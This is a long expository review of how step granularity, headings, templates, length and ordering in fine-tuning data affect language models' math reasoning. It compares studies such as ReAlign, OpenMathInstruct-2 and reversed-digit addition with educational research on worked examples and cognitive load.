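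The least obvious prediction of the analysis is that when examples are scarce, adding training steps can at first make the error grow exponentially instead of slowly. With still more steps, the error becomes bounded, and eventually the model learns the correct rule. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar rise and fall in error when they trained all the parameters of a linear-attention model, and also in a small model with the softmax attention of ordinary transformers. They suggest that this may explain why some language models get worse and then recover during fine-tuning on long written reasoning.

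The model extrapolates well beyond the length of its training examples, but the training solutions contain exact vectors instead of words, all the steps follow one rule, and the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. In an ordinary word problem, the writer of the solution has to choose which step comes next. The analysis also does not compare different layouts of the same steps. But it explains precisely why showing more of a procedure can teach a model to continue it for longer than any example did, and why showing a little more of it can also do harm.

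### Finer steps in competition mathematics

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning for Solving Math Problems*, varied how finely the training solutions divided their steps. Their experiment is the closest equivalent to Sweller and Cooper's comparison on a full-sized language model. They fine-tuned a small and a large version of Google's PaLM 2 on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Some solutions were the original human-written ones, which tend to be compact. Others came from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions that GPT-4 wrote in smaller, more explicit steps.

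Liu and colleagues tested the models on 500 other problems. They scored each model on a single answer and on a majority vote, in which the model writes 64 solutions with some randomness and submits its most common final answer. They also tried the same change of style without fine-tuning, by replacing the solutions to the four examples in a prompt.

| Source of the solutions | Small model, single answer | Small model, majority vote | Large model, single answer | Large model, majority vote |
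|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, original MATH | 17.4% | 27.2% | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| Prompt, PRM800K | 19.2% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning, original MATH | 19.8% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuning, PRM800K | 20.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, both | 22.6% | 38.8% | 35.6% | 55.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality and style of the solutions have a large effect in fine-tuning and hardly any in prompts. The majority-vote scores support this conclusion. Fine-tuning on the finer solutions instead of the original ones raised the score by 8.8 points for the small model and 5.0 for the large one, while using them in prompts never changed it by more than 0.6 points. When single answers were scored, the effects were similar in size in both settings. The finer solutions gained one or two points in fine-tuning, and in prompts they gained 1.8 points for the small model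 and lost 2.0 for the large one. With 500 test problems, chance alone could easily produce changes of this size.

The finer solutions also barely changed the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 attempts was right. For the small model, that share was 74.8% after training on the original solutions and 73.8% after training on PRM800K. For the large model, it was 82.2% and 83.4%. So the models mostly became more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally. That looks more like eliciting an existing skill than teaching a new one, although the prompts failed to elicit it.

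It is unclear how much of the gain came from the finer steps, because the two training sets differed in more than format. The set with original solutions had 11,000 examples, while the PRM800K set had 6,473 and covered only some of the problems. The PRM800K solutions were also longer, averaging 305 tokens against 250, and were written by GPT-4 rather than a human mathematician, so they may use different arguments as well as different step divisions.

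Finer steps are also not necessarily better. Liu and colleagues illustrate the two styles with a human solution and a GPT-4 solution to the same problem, which asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The human solution reaches the correct answer, 40,000, in five short sentences. The GPT-4 solution counts the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 up to 20, but it factors 200,000 incorrectly near the start and arrives at 320,000, which is too large to be a factor of 200,000.

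### How far the comparison with students goes

Written steps show intermediate results that a bare answer leaves out, giving both students and models something useful to imitate at each step. A student who sees a(1 − g) = b can learn the move that makes the problem solvable, and a model shown the running result in a parity problem can learn a rule with four cases. Showing more steps may still teach only one narrow kind of solution, as it did for Sweller and Cooper's students.

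Written-out steps make a language model's predictions easier during training and, as long as the model then writes steps of its own, give it more computation when it answers. Worked examples help human novices differently, by sparing them the effort of searching for a solution while holding its parts in working memory. A model in supervised fine-tuning isn't searching for anything and has no obvious equivalent of working memory to overload.

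## Headings, templates and length

Solutions that show more steps also tend to be longer and to have headings and a closing summary. The best-known evidence that these features matter comes from *Reformatted Alignment*, where a model's GSM8K score rose by almost ten points when GPT-3.5 put the training answers into a template with headings. A later study from NVIDIA found that a model learned better from answers without headings. Neither study changed only the headings, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

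### How ReAlign rewrites an answer

ReAlign, the method in *Reformatted Alignment*, starts from a written description of a good answer. The researchers divided requests into 46 tasks, such as writing emails and checking facts, and wrote formats for them. They based the formats on what users preferred and on formatting flaws in answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The format for mathematics consists of a brief analysis, a list of solution steps, a second list with a detailed explanation, and then the result and a conclusion.

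GPT-3.5 then received the question, the existing answer and the format, with instructions to change only the format and keep the meaning. For general data, it was allowed to leave an answer unchanged if the format didn't suit the question, but it had to rewrite every GSM8K and MATH answer. It wrote two versions of each answer, and the researchers kept the longer one.

The last step before training is filtering. The researchers kept the original answer if the rewritten one was less than half as long, because such short output usually meant that the rewriting had failed. Another filter rejects rewritten exam answers that lack the right result, but the study's exam category excludes mathematics. The study lists no filter that checks whether a rewritten mathematical solution still reaches the right answer.

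The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on either GSM8K or MATH, with either the original or the rewritten answers. Each run made three passes over roughly 7,500 training problems. The researchers then tested every model on both test sets.

| Model and training set | GSM8K score, original answers | GSM8K score, rewritten answers | MATH score, original answers | MATH score, rewritten answers |
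|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on GSM8K | 46.77% | 56.63% | 5.02% | 5.46% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on MATH | 14.48% | 25.17% | 6.14% | 7.14% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GSM8K | 57.62% | 62.47% | 7.68% | 9.02% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on MATH | 28.35% | 38.21% | 13.18% | 15.30% |

Training on the rewritten answers gave better results in all eight comparisons. It added between 5 and 11 points on GSM8K but at most about 2 points on MATH, where these models solved few problems either way.

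Both models scored about ten points higher on GSM8K after training on the rewritten MATH solutions than after training on the originals. This is weak evidence of reasoning transfer for LLaMA-2-13B, which already scored 28.7% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, according to Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2. Training on the original MATH solutions left it at about half that level, and training on the rewritten ones left it much closer to 28.7%. MATH solutions are compact, and a model that imitates them may skip steps that it needs on easier problems too. If so, the template mostly prevented the model from losing an ability it already had.

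### Explanations without the template

The rewritten GSM8K answers were two and a half times as long as the originals, so the extra length or detail might explain the gain. To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 explain each solution step by step, with a reason for every calculation but without the template. The table below shows each model's results on the test that matches its training set.

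| Training answers | Mean length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| GSM8K, with explanations | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| GSM8K, in the template | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| MATH, original | 244 | 6.14% | 13.18% |
| MATH, with explanations | 294 | 7.30% | 13.94% |
| MATH, in the template | 375 | 7.14% | 15.30% |

On GSM8K, the explanations were slightly longer than the template answers, yet they raised LLaMA's score by less than two points and lowered Mistral's by almost eight. *Reformatted Alignment* concludes that a well-organised format helps more than step-by-step explanation, and that length isn't decisive. The conclusion about length is well supported for GSM8K. On MATH, the explanations and the template scored about the same for LLaMA, and the template scored 1.4 points higher for Mistral.

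The first conclusion is weaker, because the explanations also followed a set format. GPT-3.5 was given an example problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The example explanation is a numbered list. The first item restates the problem, the next two give a reason for each calculation and add that it involves "simple division" or addition, and the last repeats the total of 72. Both sets of answers therefore had numbered steps, but they differed in their headings and in how much they commented on easy arithmetic. A model may gain nothing from learning to write such comments.

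### What else could explain the gain

GPT-3.5 may have improved the answers' content as well as their layout. It was told to keep the content, but the template calls for a detailed explanation that many original answers lacked, and keeping the longer of two versions favoured additions.

Even without additions, a model's wording may be easier for another model to learn from than a person's. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on detailed human solutions to 50 competition-style problems, and the model then solved 4.47% of a hard test set. When a related model edited the solutions before training, the score rose to 7.82% with one set of instructions and 10.03% with another, although the edited solutions were shorter. The edits were supposed to add self-checks, but the same instructions hardly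 helped when a model had written the original solutions. The score was 11.49% before editing and 12.08% or 12.36% after. This suggests that much of the benefit came from replacing human wording. People also wrote GSM8K's original answers, so part of ReAlign's gain could have the same cause.

The scoring is also a problem, because the test program takes the last number in the model's text as its answer. One of the study's examples of a rewritten solution correctly finds that 112 three-digit numbers below 500 have a repeated digit, but its concluding sentence puts 500 after 112, so the program would mark it wrong. An example of an explanation ends with "4 rows of 8 people", so the program would take 8 as the answer when the right answer is 4. The original solutions shown in the study's prompts end with the bare answer on its own line, which the program reads correctly.

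Such errors would probably lower the scores for rewritten answers, so they are unlikely to explain the gain over the originals. But they could well distort the comparison between the template and the explanations, because the two end differently. The rule also suits MATH badly, because many of its answers are fractions or algebraic expressions. In other settings, answer format can have a large effect on scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy rose and fell with how often the model put its answer in the box the scoring program looks for. On some tests, though, accuracy kept improving after nearly all answers had the box.

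The Mistral results are also inconsistent. In the main results, Mistral scores 57.62% on GSM8K after training on the original answers and 62.47% after training on the rewritten ones. In the comparison with explanations, the corresponding scores are 61.25% and 68.16%. If these come from separate training runs, repeating a run can change the score by four to six points, about as much as the template adds. The LLaMA gain is about twice that size, so it is less likely to be due to this variation.

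This uncertainty also undermines the study's conclusion that the best formats are those people find natural. The researchers tried a version of the template that put equations between special marks, as in <<1+2=3>>, and argued that it did worse because people don't write that way. But LLaMA did slightly better with the marks, at 57.01% against 56.63%. Mistral did worse with them, at 63.61% against 68.16%, but the main results give its score with the ordinary template as only 62.47%. The same doubt applies to a version that separated the calculations from the prose.

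Other evidence goes against the idea. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points to earlier work in which student models sometimes learned poorly from reasoning written by people. In Du and colleagues' study, for example, volunteers who had competed in mathematics explained their thinking in more depth than most textbooks do, but models trained on their explanations solved about 4 to 6% of the test problems. A model trained on a reasoning model's solutions to the same 50 problems solved 19.29%.

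### A study in which headings did worse

Meta's Llama 3.1 models usually solve math problems under headings such as "## Step 1: Understand the constraints of the problem". In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) considered this format too wordy and wrote a few sample solutions in ordinary paragraphs and equations. They had the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write 64 solutions in each style to each of about 6,500 MATH problems, and used these solutions to train the base version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

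With the plain samples in the prompt, the large model still used its normal headings 57% of the time. When Toshniwal and colleagues removed the special tokens that mark who is speaking in a chat, this fell to 0.1%. The model could evidently write plain solutions, but its training had taught it to use headings when the prompt was formatted as a chat.

The usual prompt produced about 350,000 usable solutions and the plain-style prompt about 268,000. To make the comparison fair, Toshniwal and colleagues kept only questions that had solutions in both styles, with the same number of solutions per question. This left about 260,000 solutions in each set. They trained the student four times on each set and tested it on 1,000 other MATH problems.

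| Style of the training solutions | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| With step headings | 331 | 40.6% ± 0.6 |
| Plain | 237 | 44.5% ± 0.8 |

The difference of 3.9 points is much larger than the variation between runs, so this result is more reliable than any single comparison in *Reformatted Alignment*. (The plain solutions were 28% shorter than the others, not 40% as the study says. It is the headed solutions that were 40% longer than the plain ones.)

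The comparison still varies more than the headings, because the large model solved each problem afresh in each style, so the two sets contain different reasoning. It wrote the headed solutions from the question alone and the plain ones after seeing sample solutions. In one example from Toshniwal and colleagues, someone throws four identical darts at four identical boards and lists how many darts hit each board, from most to fewest. The problem is to count the possible lists, and both solutions find five. The headed solution first restates the question and announces a plan. The plain one leaves most of this out but works through each sum piece by piece, as in 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 + 0 = 4, which the headed one does not. Some of the plain sample solutions also contain numbered steps.

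The starting points also differed. ReAlign expanded short human solutions, and its template probably spelled out calculations that the originals ran together. The Llama solutions were already complete, so their headings mainly added remarks about what would come next. If written-out calculations help a student and commentary doesn't, that would explain both results, as well as why ReAlign's wordy explanations did poorly. But this is an after-the-fact interpretation that neither study tested.

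The effect may also depend on the model being trained. Toshniwal and colleagues made all their choices using the 8-billion-parameter model. When their finished dataset helped the 70-billion-parameter model on only some tests, they suggested that their solution format might suit weaker models better.

### Smaller tests of headings and tags

Du and colleagues come close to testing headings while keeping the solutions fixed. They reorganised their volunteers' solutions to the 50 problems into phases, under headings such as "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." and "I think this approach works!", to make them more like the solutions of reasoning models, which try ideas, detect mistakes and start again. Accuracy went from 5.51% to 5.04%, a difference of about one problem in a test set of 256. The reorganisation also changed some of the content, and 50 training examples are very few. But 50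 solutions to the same problems from a reasoning model had a large effect, so headings that name the phases of exploratory reasoning seem to be a poor substitute for the exploration.

Labels did better in an experiment by Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 difficult problems twice, once normally and once starting each sentence with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose", "verify" and "summarize". They then fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set of solutions. The model trained on tagged solutions scored higher on all six tests, for example 84.53% against 82.00% on 500 MATH problems and 36.20% against 33.66% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of these differences are about the size of the error margins, but their consistency across the six tests is somewhat encouraging.

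However, asking DeepSeek-R1 for tags also cut its average reasoning on the MATH problems from 2,945 tokens to 1,577, with no loss of accuracy. Dong and Fan limited training examples to about 4,000 tokens, so the untagged solutions to difficult problems were probably cut off more often than the tagged ones.

Cutting reasoning short in the training data can do more harm than removing it, as *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found with models that learn to carry out tasks on websites. Students completed 41.5% of tasks when trained with the teacher's full reasoning, 33.6% when trained without any, 31.0% when each block of reasoning was cut to its first 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut to 250. The students presumably learned to stop reasoning partway through. If reasoning was also cut short in Dong and Fan's untagged set, the tags would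 look more helpful than they are.

Tags can be new tokens instead of words. *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (2023) adds such tokens to the model's vocabulary and places one before each reasoning step during fine-tuning. When the model answers a question, it chooses a type of planning token before writing each step. The tokens add a little computation as well as a label, so either could explain a gain. In a model that can already reason well, headings may make no difference. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) asks models to write headings such as "### Step 1" and "### Step 2", only to divide their reasoning into parts, and reports no loss of performance. This result is about prompting, though, and a model that follows such an instruction without trouble could still learn worse from examples with headings.

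### Length

A template nearly always makes an answer longer, so it helps to know what length does by itself. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares short and long solutions that follow the same plan, in models that are answering questions. Across 25 models, extra tokens did almost nothing for most reasoning models. Where longer solutions did better, it was because of checking and validation. In a second set of experiments, making solutions wordier without changing the reasoning gained 1 to 4 percentage points by the paper's stricter measure, while filler of the same length gained nothing.

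In training, too, the effect of length depends on what the added tokens contain. When Mistral AI put more long chains of thought into the fine-tuning data for its *Ministral 3* (2026) models, their scores on science and mathematics tests improved, but they also learned to doubt and correct themselves excessively, which the company considered unsuitable for a general chat model.

Long answers can also be a poor match for small student models or easy problems. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often learn less from long chains of thought than from short ones, while larger models can learn from the long ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared pairs of models of the same family and size, in which one model had extended training on chains of thought. On easy problems, this training lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4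 by 6.69 points and made it use 16 times as many tokens. The smaller Phi-4-mini gained 15 points and used about 11 times as many. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether long answers help, and a small model that starts out weak may have more to gain from writing out its work.

The fairest way to vary length is to use several solutions by the same teacher to the same questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this by building three versions of the S1 dataset, from the shortest, longest and randomly chosen chains. Students trained on the shortest chains did best. But a teacher's shortest solution is often the one with the fewest wrong turns, so the students may have benefited from more direct reasoning rather than brevity.

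Researchers can also shorten a given solution. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) argues that long solutions contain transitional passages to which the model pays little attention when it writes the answer, and that students learn more effectively without them. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) deletes individual tokens instead. Students trained on the clipped text copied its style, omitting articles and using less punctuation, but their reasoning stayed valid even after heavy deletion.

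Words that look like filler may still matter in training. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces* points out that student models have difficulty predicting remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" in a teacher's solution. These remarks therefore have a large effect on the student's parameters, and removing them is part of the paper's method for making solutions less useful as training data. A token count does not distinguish them from a fixed heading, which the student soon learns to predict, but the two probably have very different effects.

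### Labels and redundant text for students

Psychologists have tested labels on human learners with much tighter control. Richard Catrambone studied subgoal labels, which name the purpose of a group of steps. In his 1998 paper *The Subgoal Learning Model*, students learned a probability method from worked examples. One example concerned 219 lawyers, of whom 180 owned one briefcase, 17 owned two, 13 owned three and 9 owned four. The solution calculates 1 × 180 + 2 × 17 + 3 × 13 + 4 × 9 = 289, then divides by 219 to get an average of 1.32.

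Some students saw the 289 labelled as the total number of briefcases, and others saw the same calculation without a label. Catrambone then gave them problems that either stated the total or required them to find it another way, such as by simple addition. Students who had seen the label solved more of these. Those who hadn't were more likely to treat the multiplying and adding as a fixed routine, and got stuck when it didn't apply.

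Catrambone also tried the Greek letter Ω as a label. Although it has no connection to briefcases or totals, it also helped, at least for students with a stronger background in mathematics. His explanation is that a label shows learners which steps belong together and leads them to ask why. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the grouping rather than the label's meaning.

A descriptive heading could help a fine-tuned language model by setting a goal for the tokens that follow. For example, the model might write "Total number of briefcases" before calculating the total. If the question already gives the total, the heading still fits, and the model can copy the number instead of multiplying. Whether models use headings this way is an open question.

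Extra text can also hinder students. People learn less when material includes repetition they don't need, which is called the redundancy effect. Castro-Alonso and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Chandler and Sweller, who taught students how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body. The diagram was clear by itself, and students learned best from it alone. They learned more when the text was separate from the diagram than when it was inside, presumably because separate text was easier to ignore.

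In cognitive load theory, such repetition is extraneous load, but Castro-Alonso and colleagues note that a little repetition sometimes helps, and that text redundant for an expert may be necessary for a novice. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 57 studies, Adesope and Nesbit found that students who both heard and read the same words learned more than students who only heard them, and about as much as those who only read them.

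A heading such as "Understand the constraints of the problem", followed by a restatement of the question, is redundant in this sense. Leaving out such text may help a model too, but probably not by freeing working memory.

### An experiment on headings alone

A clean test would start from finished solutions and let a simple program insert the headings, so that no language model could change the sentences. In the shopping problem, every version would contain the same four calculations in the same order and end with "The final answer is 8". The versions would differ only in what comes before each step. For the step "The books cost 2 × 15 = 30", they could look like this:

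| Version | Text before the step | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A line break | The baseline |
| Numbered | "## Step 2" | Whether visible grouping helps |
| Descriptive | "## Step 2: Cost of the books" | Whether naming the goal helps further |
| Misplaced | "## Step 2: Change from 50" | Whether the meaning of the heading matters |
| Filler | As many meaningless tokens as in the descriptive heading | Whether the extra length matters |

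The numbered heading resembles Catrambone's Ω, and the descriptive one resembles his full label. The descriptive heading adds content because it gives the step's purpose. The method in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens* can show this difference by shuffling answers among questions and checking which tokens a model can still predict. "Step 2" would still be easy to predict after shuffling, but "Cost of the books" would not, since it depends on the question.

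All versions would need the same questions, the same number of examples and the same number of training updates. The test program should accept a correct answer wherever it appears in the text, and no training answer should be so long that it gets cut off. Each version would also need several training runs. If two equally good models disagree on a fifth of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with one right and the other wrong, chance alone gives the difference in their scores a standard error of about 1.2 points. A single pair of runs could therefore show a two-point difference even if the format had no effect.

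The experiment should be run twice, starting once from GSM8K's short human solutions and once from a model's longer ones. If headings help with the short solutions and hurt with the longer ones, ReAlign and OpenMathInstruct-2 got different results because a student model's need for headings depends on the starting solutions. If headings make no difference in either run, the earlier gains and losses came from the sentences around them.

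## Placement and order of the parts

An author can rearrange a solution without adding or removing anything. A calculation can appear next to the sentence it belongs to or in a separate block, and a result can come before or after its reasons. Research on students has mostly looked at the distance between parts, and suggests that people learn less when related parts are far apart on the page. For language models, distance seems to matter little in answers of ordinary length, but order can matter a great deal because a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

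### A solution beside its diagram

Suppose a geometry problem shows triangle ABC, with side BC extended past C to a point D. The angle at A is 50 degrees, the angle at B is 60 degrees, and the student has to find angle ACD. A textbook might print this solution beside the diagram: "Angle ACB = 180 − 50 − 60 = 70. Angle ACD = 180 − 70 = 110." To follow it, a student has to read "ACB", find that angle in the diagram, remember it while returning to the text for its size, and then do the same for ACD. The textbook could instead write the steps in the diagram, with "1. 180 − 50 − 60 = 70" inside the triangle at C and "2. 180 − 70 = 110" just outside it. The steps are the same, but the student no longer has to search for the angles. Psychologists use the term "split attention" for the extra effort of combining a diagram with text printed apart from it.

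In *Guidance During Mathematical Problem Solving* (1988), Tarmizi and Sweller tried to extend the success of worked examples from algebra to geometry. Examples with the text beside the diagram helped students no more than solving problems did, but examples with the steps written into the diagram helped more. Placement hadn't been an issue in the earlier experiments because an algebra solution is a single column of equations.

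In *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), Chandler and Sweller followed electrical trainees in industry for three months. The trainees had to combine the diagrams with the text to understand their materials, and those whose materials integrated the two did better throughout. The benefit depended on learners needing both, because in the same paper's lesson on blood flow, where the diagram was clear by itself, learners did worse when the text was integrated.

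Castro-Alonso and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of the effect. Ginns (2006) found an average advantage of 0.72 standard deviations for integrated layouts across 37 results, and Schroeder and Cenkci (2018) found 0.63 across 58. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller figure means the average student with an integrated layout does better than about 74% of students with a separated one. But several recent experiments that reused earlier materials, sometimes with slight changes, found no difference. Students who already know the subject also don't always benefit.

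Students can also connect separated text and pictures themselves. De Koning and colleagues (2020) told students to imagine moving each piece of text to its place in the picture, and found no significant difference between these students and others who had an integrated layout. This fits the idea that a separated layout does harm by making students search and match, since a good matching strategy seems to remove most of the harm.

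### Calculations apart from the prose

Training answers for language models seldom contain diagrams, so the nearest equivalent is a solution that explains its plan in words and puts the calculations elsewhere. *Reformatted Alignment* tried this on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a variant of its headed template.

| Training answers | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
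| Original | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| Template, calculations separate | 55.57% | 62.09% |
| Template, calculations in the prose | 56.63% | 68.16% |

Separating the calculations lowered LLaMA's score by about one percentage point, or 14 of the 1,319 test problems, and preserved nearly nine points of the template's gain. Mistral's score fell by six points, almost the whole gain. However, its score with the ordinary template differed by about as much between two parts of the study, so the layout may not have caused the drop. ChatGPT also wrote the separated solutions and may have changed more than the position of the calculations. The experiment is therefore not reliable evidence that split attention harms models' performance.

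There is little reason to expect that putting the calculations in a separate block would cause trouble. When a model writes "3 × 4 =" there, it can draw directly on "3 pens at 4 dollars each" in the question, however many tokens lie between them. It does have to learn which of the earlier numbers to use, and this gets harder with more candidates. In the shopping problem there are few candidates, and the calculations follow the order of the plan. Thirty similar calculations in a block at the end of a long solution might well cause trouble, but mainly because each one would be easy to confuse with its neighbours.

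### Facts that appear together in training

Another kind of nearness does affect how well models reason. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why intermediate steps help, since writing them gives the model no new information about the world. They answered that training texts tend to cover small groups of related facts. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but probably doesn't describe the city's climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

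To put this in terms of probability, suppose A affects C only through B. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when A is false, while C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. If A is true, the probability of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has seen A with B, and B with C, can reach this figure by writing down a value for B first and averaging its answers over several attempts. If it has never seen A with C and answers directly, it tends to give the overall probability of C, which is 0.485 if A is true half the time.

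Prystawski and colleagues tested this with ten artificial networks, each with 100 binary variables. For each network, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. In the main condition, each sample contained only a neighbourhood of variables that influenced one another, and 25 pairs of related variables never appeared together. They then tested the model on those pairs. Its estimates were much more accurate when it wrote out relevant intermediate variables than when it answered directly. Writing intermediate variables didn't help noticeably when each training sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another. A model that had to learn the same relationships directly, from complete samples that included the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well as one trained on local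 samples.

The variables in each sample were in random order, so this result isn't evidence for split attention. To be "local", two variables only had to appear in the same sample, however far apart. By that standard, a calculation and its explanation are equally close in both layouts of the shopping problem. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, but if the result carries over, a useful step is one that connects things that often appeared together in the base model's training data. That data probably includes 3 × 4 with 12 many times, but never this particular question with the answer 8.

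### Adding from the left and from the right

Unlike a student, a model can't read ahead to make sense of a puzzling step. It predicts each token from the ones before it, so changing the order of an answer can change how hard each part is to produce. For example, people usually work out 128 + 367 from the right but read and write the result, 495, from the left, so a model that follows the usual written order has to produce the 4 first.

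| Order | Digit | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | 5 | 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 |
| | 9 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, with nothing to carry |
| | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| From the left | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4, unless the tens carry; they come to 8 or 9, so they don't |
| | 9 | 2 + 6 = 8, unless the units carry; they come to 15, so the digit is 9 |
| | 5 | 8 + 7 = 15, so the digit is 5 |

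A model that writes a sum from the left can sometimes ignore the units when it writes the first digit, but not always. In 138 + 367, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on the units. The sum is 505, whereas 131 + 367 is 498. The model therefore has to be ready to use every digit of both numbers before it writes anything. If it writes the sum from the right, each digit depends only on the two digits in that column and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases, the same in every column. The answer doesn't show the carry, but the model can work it out from the previous column. For example, if 8 and 7 gave a 5, their sum was more than 9, so the carry is 1.

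Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, compared the two orders on sums of numbers with up to three digits. Their model had only 10.6 million parameters and treated each character as a token. With the usual order, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, as in 128 + 367 = 594, accuracy rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, to nearly 100%. This result bears on whether format can do more than elicit an existing skill. The model started from random parameters and had no such skill, so the reversed order must have made addition easier to learn.

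Lee and colleagues also tested what the models had learned by giving them two random wrong digits at the start of an answer and checking the third. In the usual order the third digit is the units digit, which depends only on the last column. The wrong digits shouldn't matter, since 8 + 7 ends in 5 whatever comes before it, yet the model got the third digit right only 49.88% of the time. The model with reversed answers was right 81.26% of the time and never off by more than one. This would be expected if it added the column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong.

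*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests how a model could learn to depend on earlier digits that it doesn't need. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier digits, which contain clues. In 495, for example, the 9 shows that the units carried, because the tens digits, 2 and 6, add up to only 8. Training that hid the earlier digits from the model needed fewer examples than ordinary training, though slightly more than training with reversed answers.

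The comparison by Lee and colleagues didn't fully isolate the effect of order, because the reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end and the ordinary ones didn't. The signs replaced an earlier method of padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length, which had improved results in both orders. But *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* used padded numbers and also found reversed answers easier to learn from, so the order itself probably explains much of the difference.

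Reversal doesn't help with every kind of sum. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the same size on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The model learned faster with the usual order. In both orders it learned the digits from thousands down to units, the opposite of how people add.

They argue that the model first learns whatever correlations are easiest to find. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so the model can improve its guess at the thousands digit straight away. It can't do the same for the units digit because, as in the parity problem, knowing all but one of the relevant digits is no better than knowing none. Two numbers have only 100 combinations of units digits, while four have 10,000, which may be why reversal helped Lee and colleagues' model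 but not this one.

In a reversed answer, the thousands digit comes last, so the model can't use it when writing the other three. In one check, Zhao and colleagues left that digit in place but stopped training the model to predict it. The model then never learned the other digits and got each of them wrong about 90% of the time, as it would by guessing. This result also matters for where to put explanations, because learning to predict a later token can help a model predict earlier ones, through the parameters that all the predictions share.

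### When the easier order is unfamiliar

The best format depends partly on what a model has already been trained on. GPT-3 had already read a great deal of ordinary arithmetic, and when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on addition, reversed answers gave worse results than ordinary ones. Their small models also learned four-digit addition fastest when the new examples had the same format as their earlier three-digit ones. Switching formats was especially hard for the models trained on the most detailed written-out steps, and the researchers suspect that these models first had to unlearn a rigid and wordy format.

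Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar problem in a much larger model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, without training it any further. Dalton tested three successive versions: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final one after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All three added numbers of two, four or six digits, and in one condition Dalton instructed them to write the result from right to left.

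| Version | Usual order | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.6% | 22.7% |
| After training on preferences | 78.7% | 43.8% |
| Final model | 85.9% | 56.9% |

The two columns come from different sums. The usual-order column covers 384 problems, half of them random and half built around particular patterns of carrying, while the reversed-order column covers 192 random problems. This difference can't account for drops of this size, because even the hardest group of problems in the usual order gave accuracies of 65.6% to 73.8%, well above all the results for reversed answers.

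The reported scores don't show whether the model added incorrectly or found 495 and then failed to reverse it. On half of the prompts it could reason in writing first, so it could have added in its usual way and reversed the digits at the end. The later versions' scores may have fallen less because those versions follow unusual instructions better.

Another of Dalton's conditions suggests that unfamiliarity does harm of its own. Here the model wrote its answer in the usual way, but the question had a vertical bar between the digits of each number. The final model's accuracy fell to 56.3%, about as low as with reversed answers, even though the bars didn't change the order of anything. (These were different sums again.)

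The best order for a training answer depends on the model. An untrained model learns to add two numbers more easily when the answer starts with the rightmost digit, because each digit is then simpler to predict. A model that already strongly tends to write numbers from the left must unlearn this before it can benefit, and a small fine-tuning set may not be enough. Large models also often treat several digits as one token, so they may predict 495 in a single step instead of digit by digit.

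### Explaining before or after the answer

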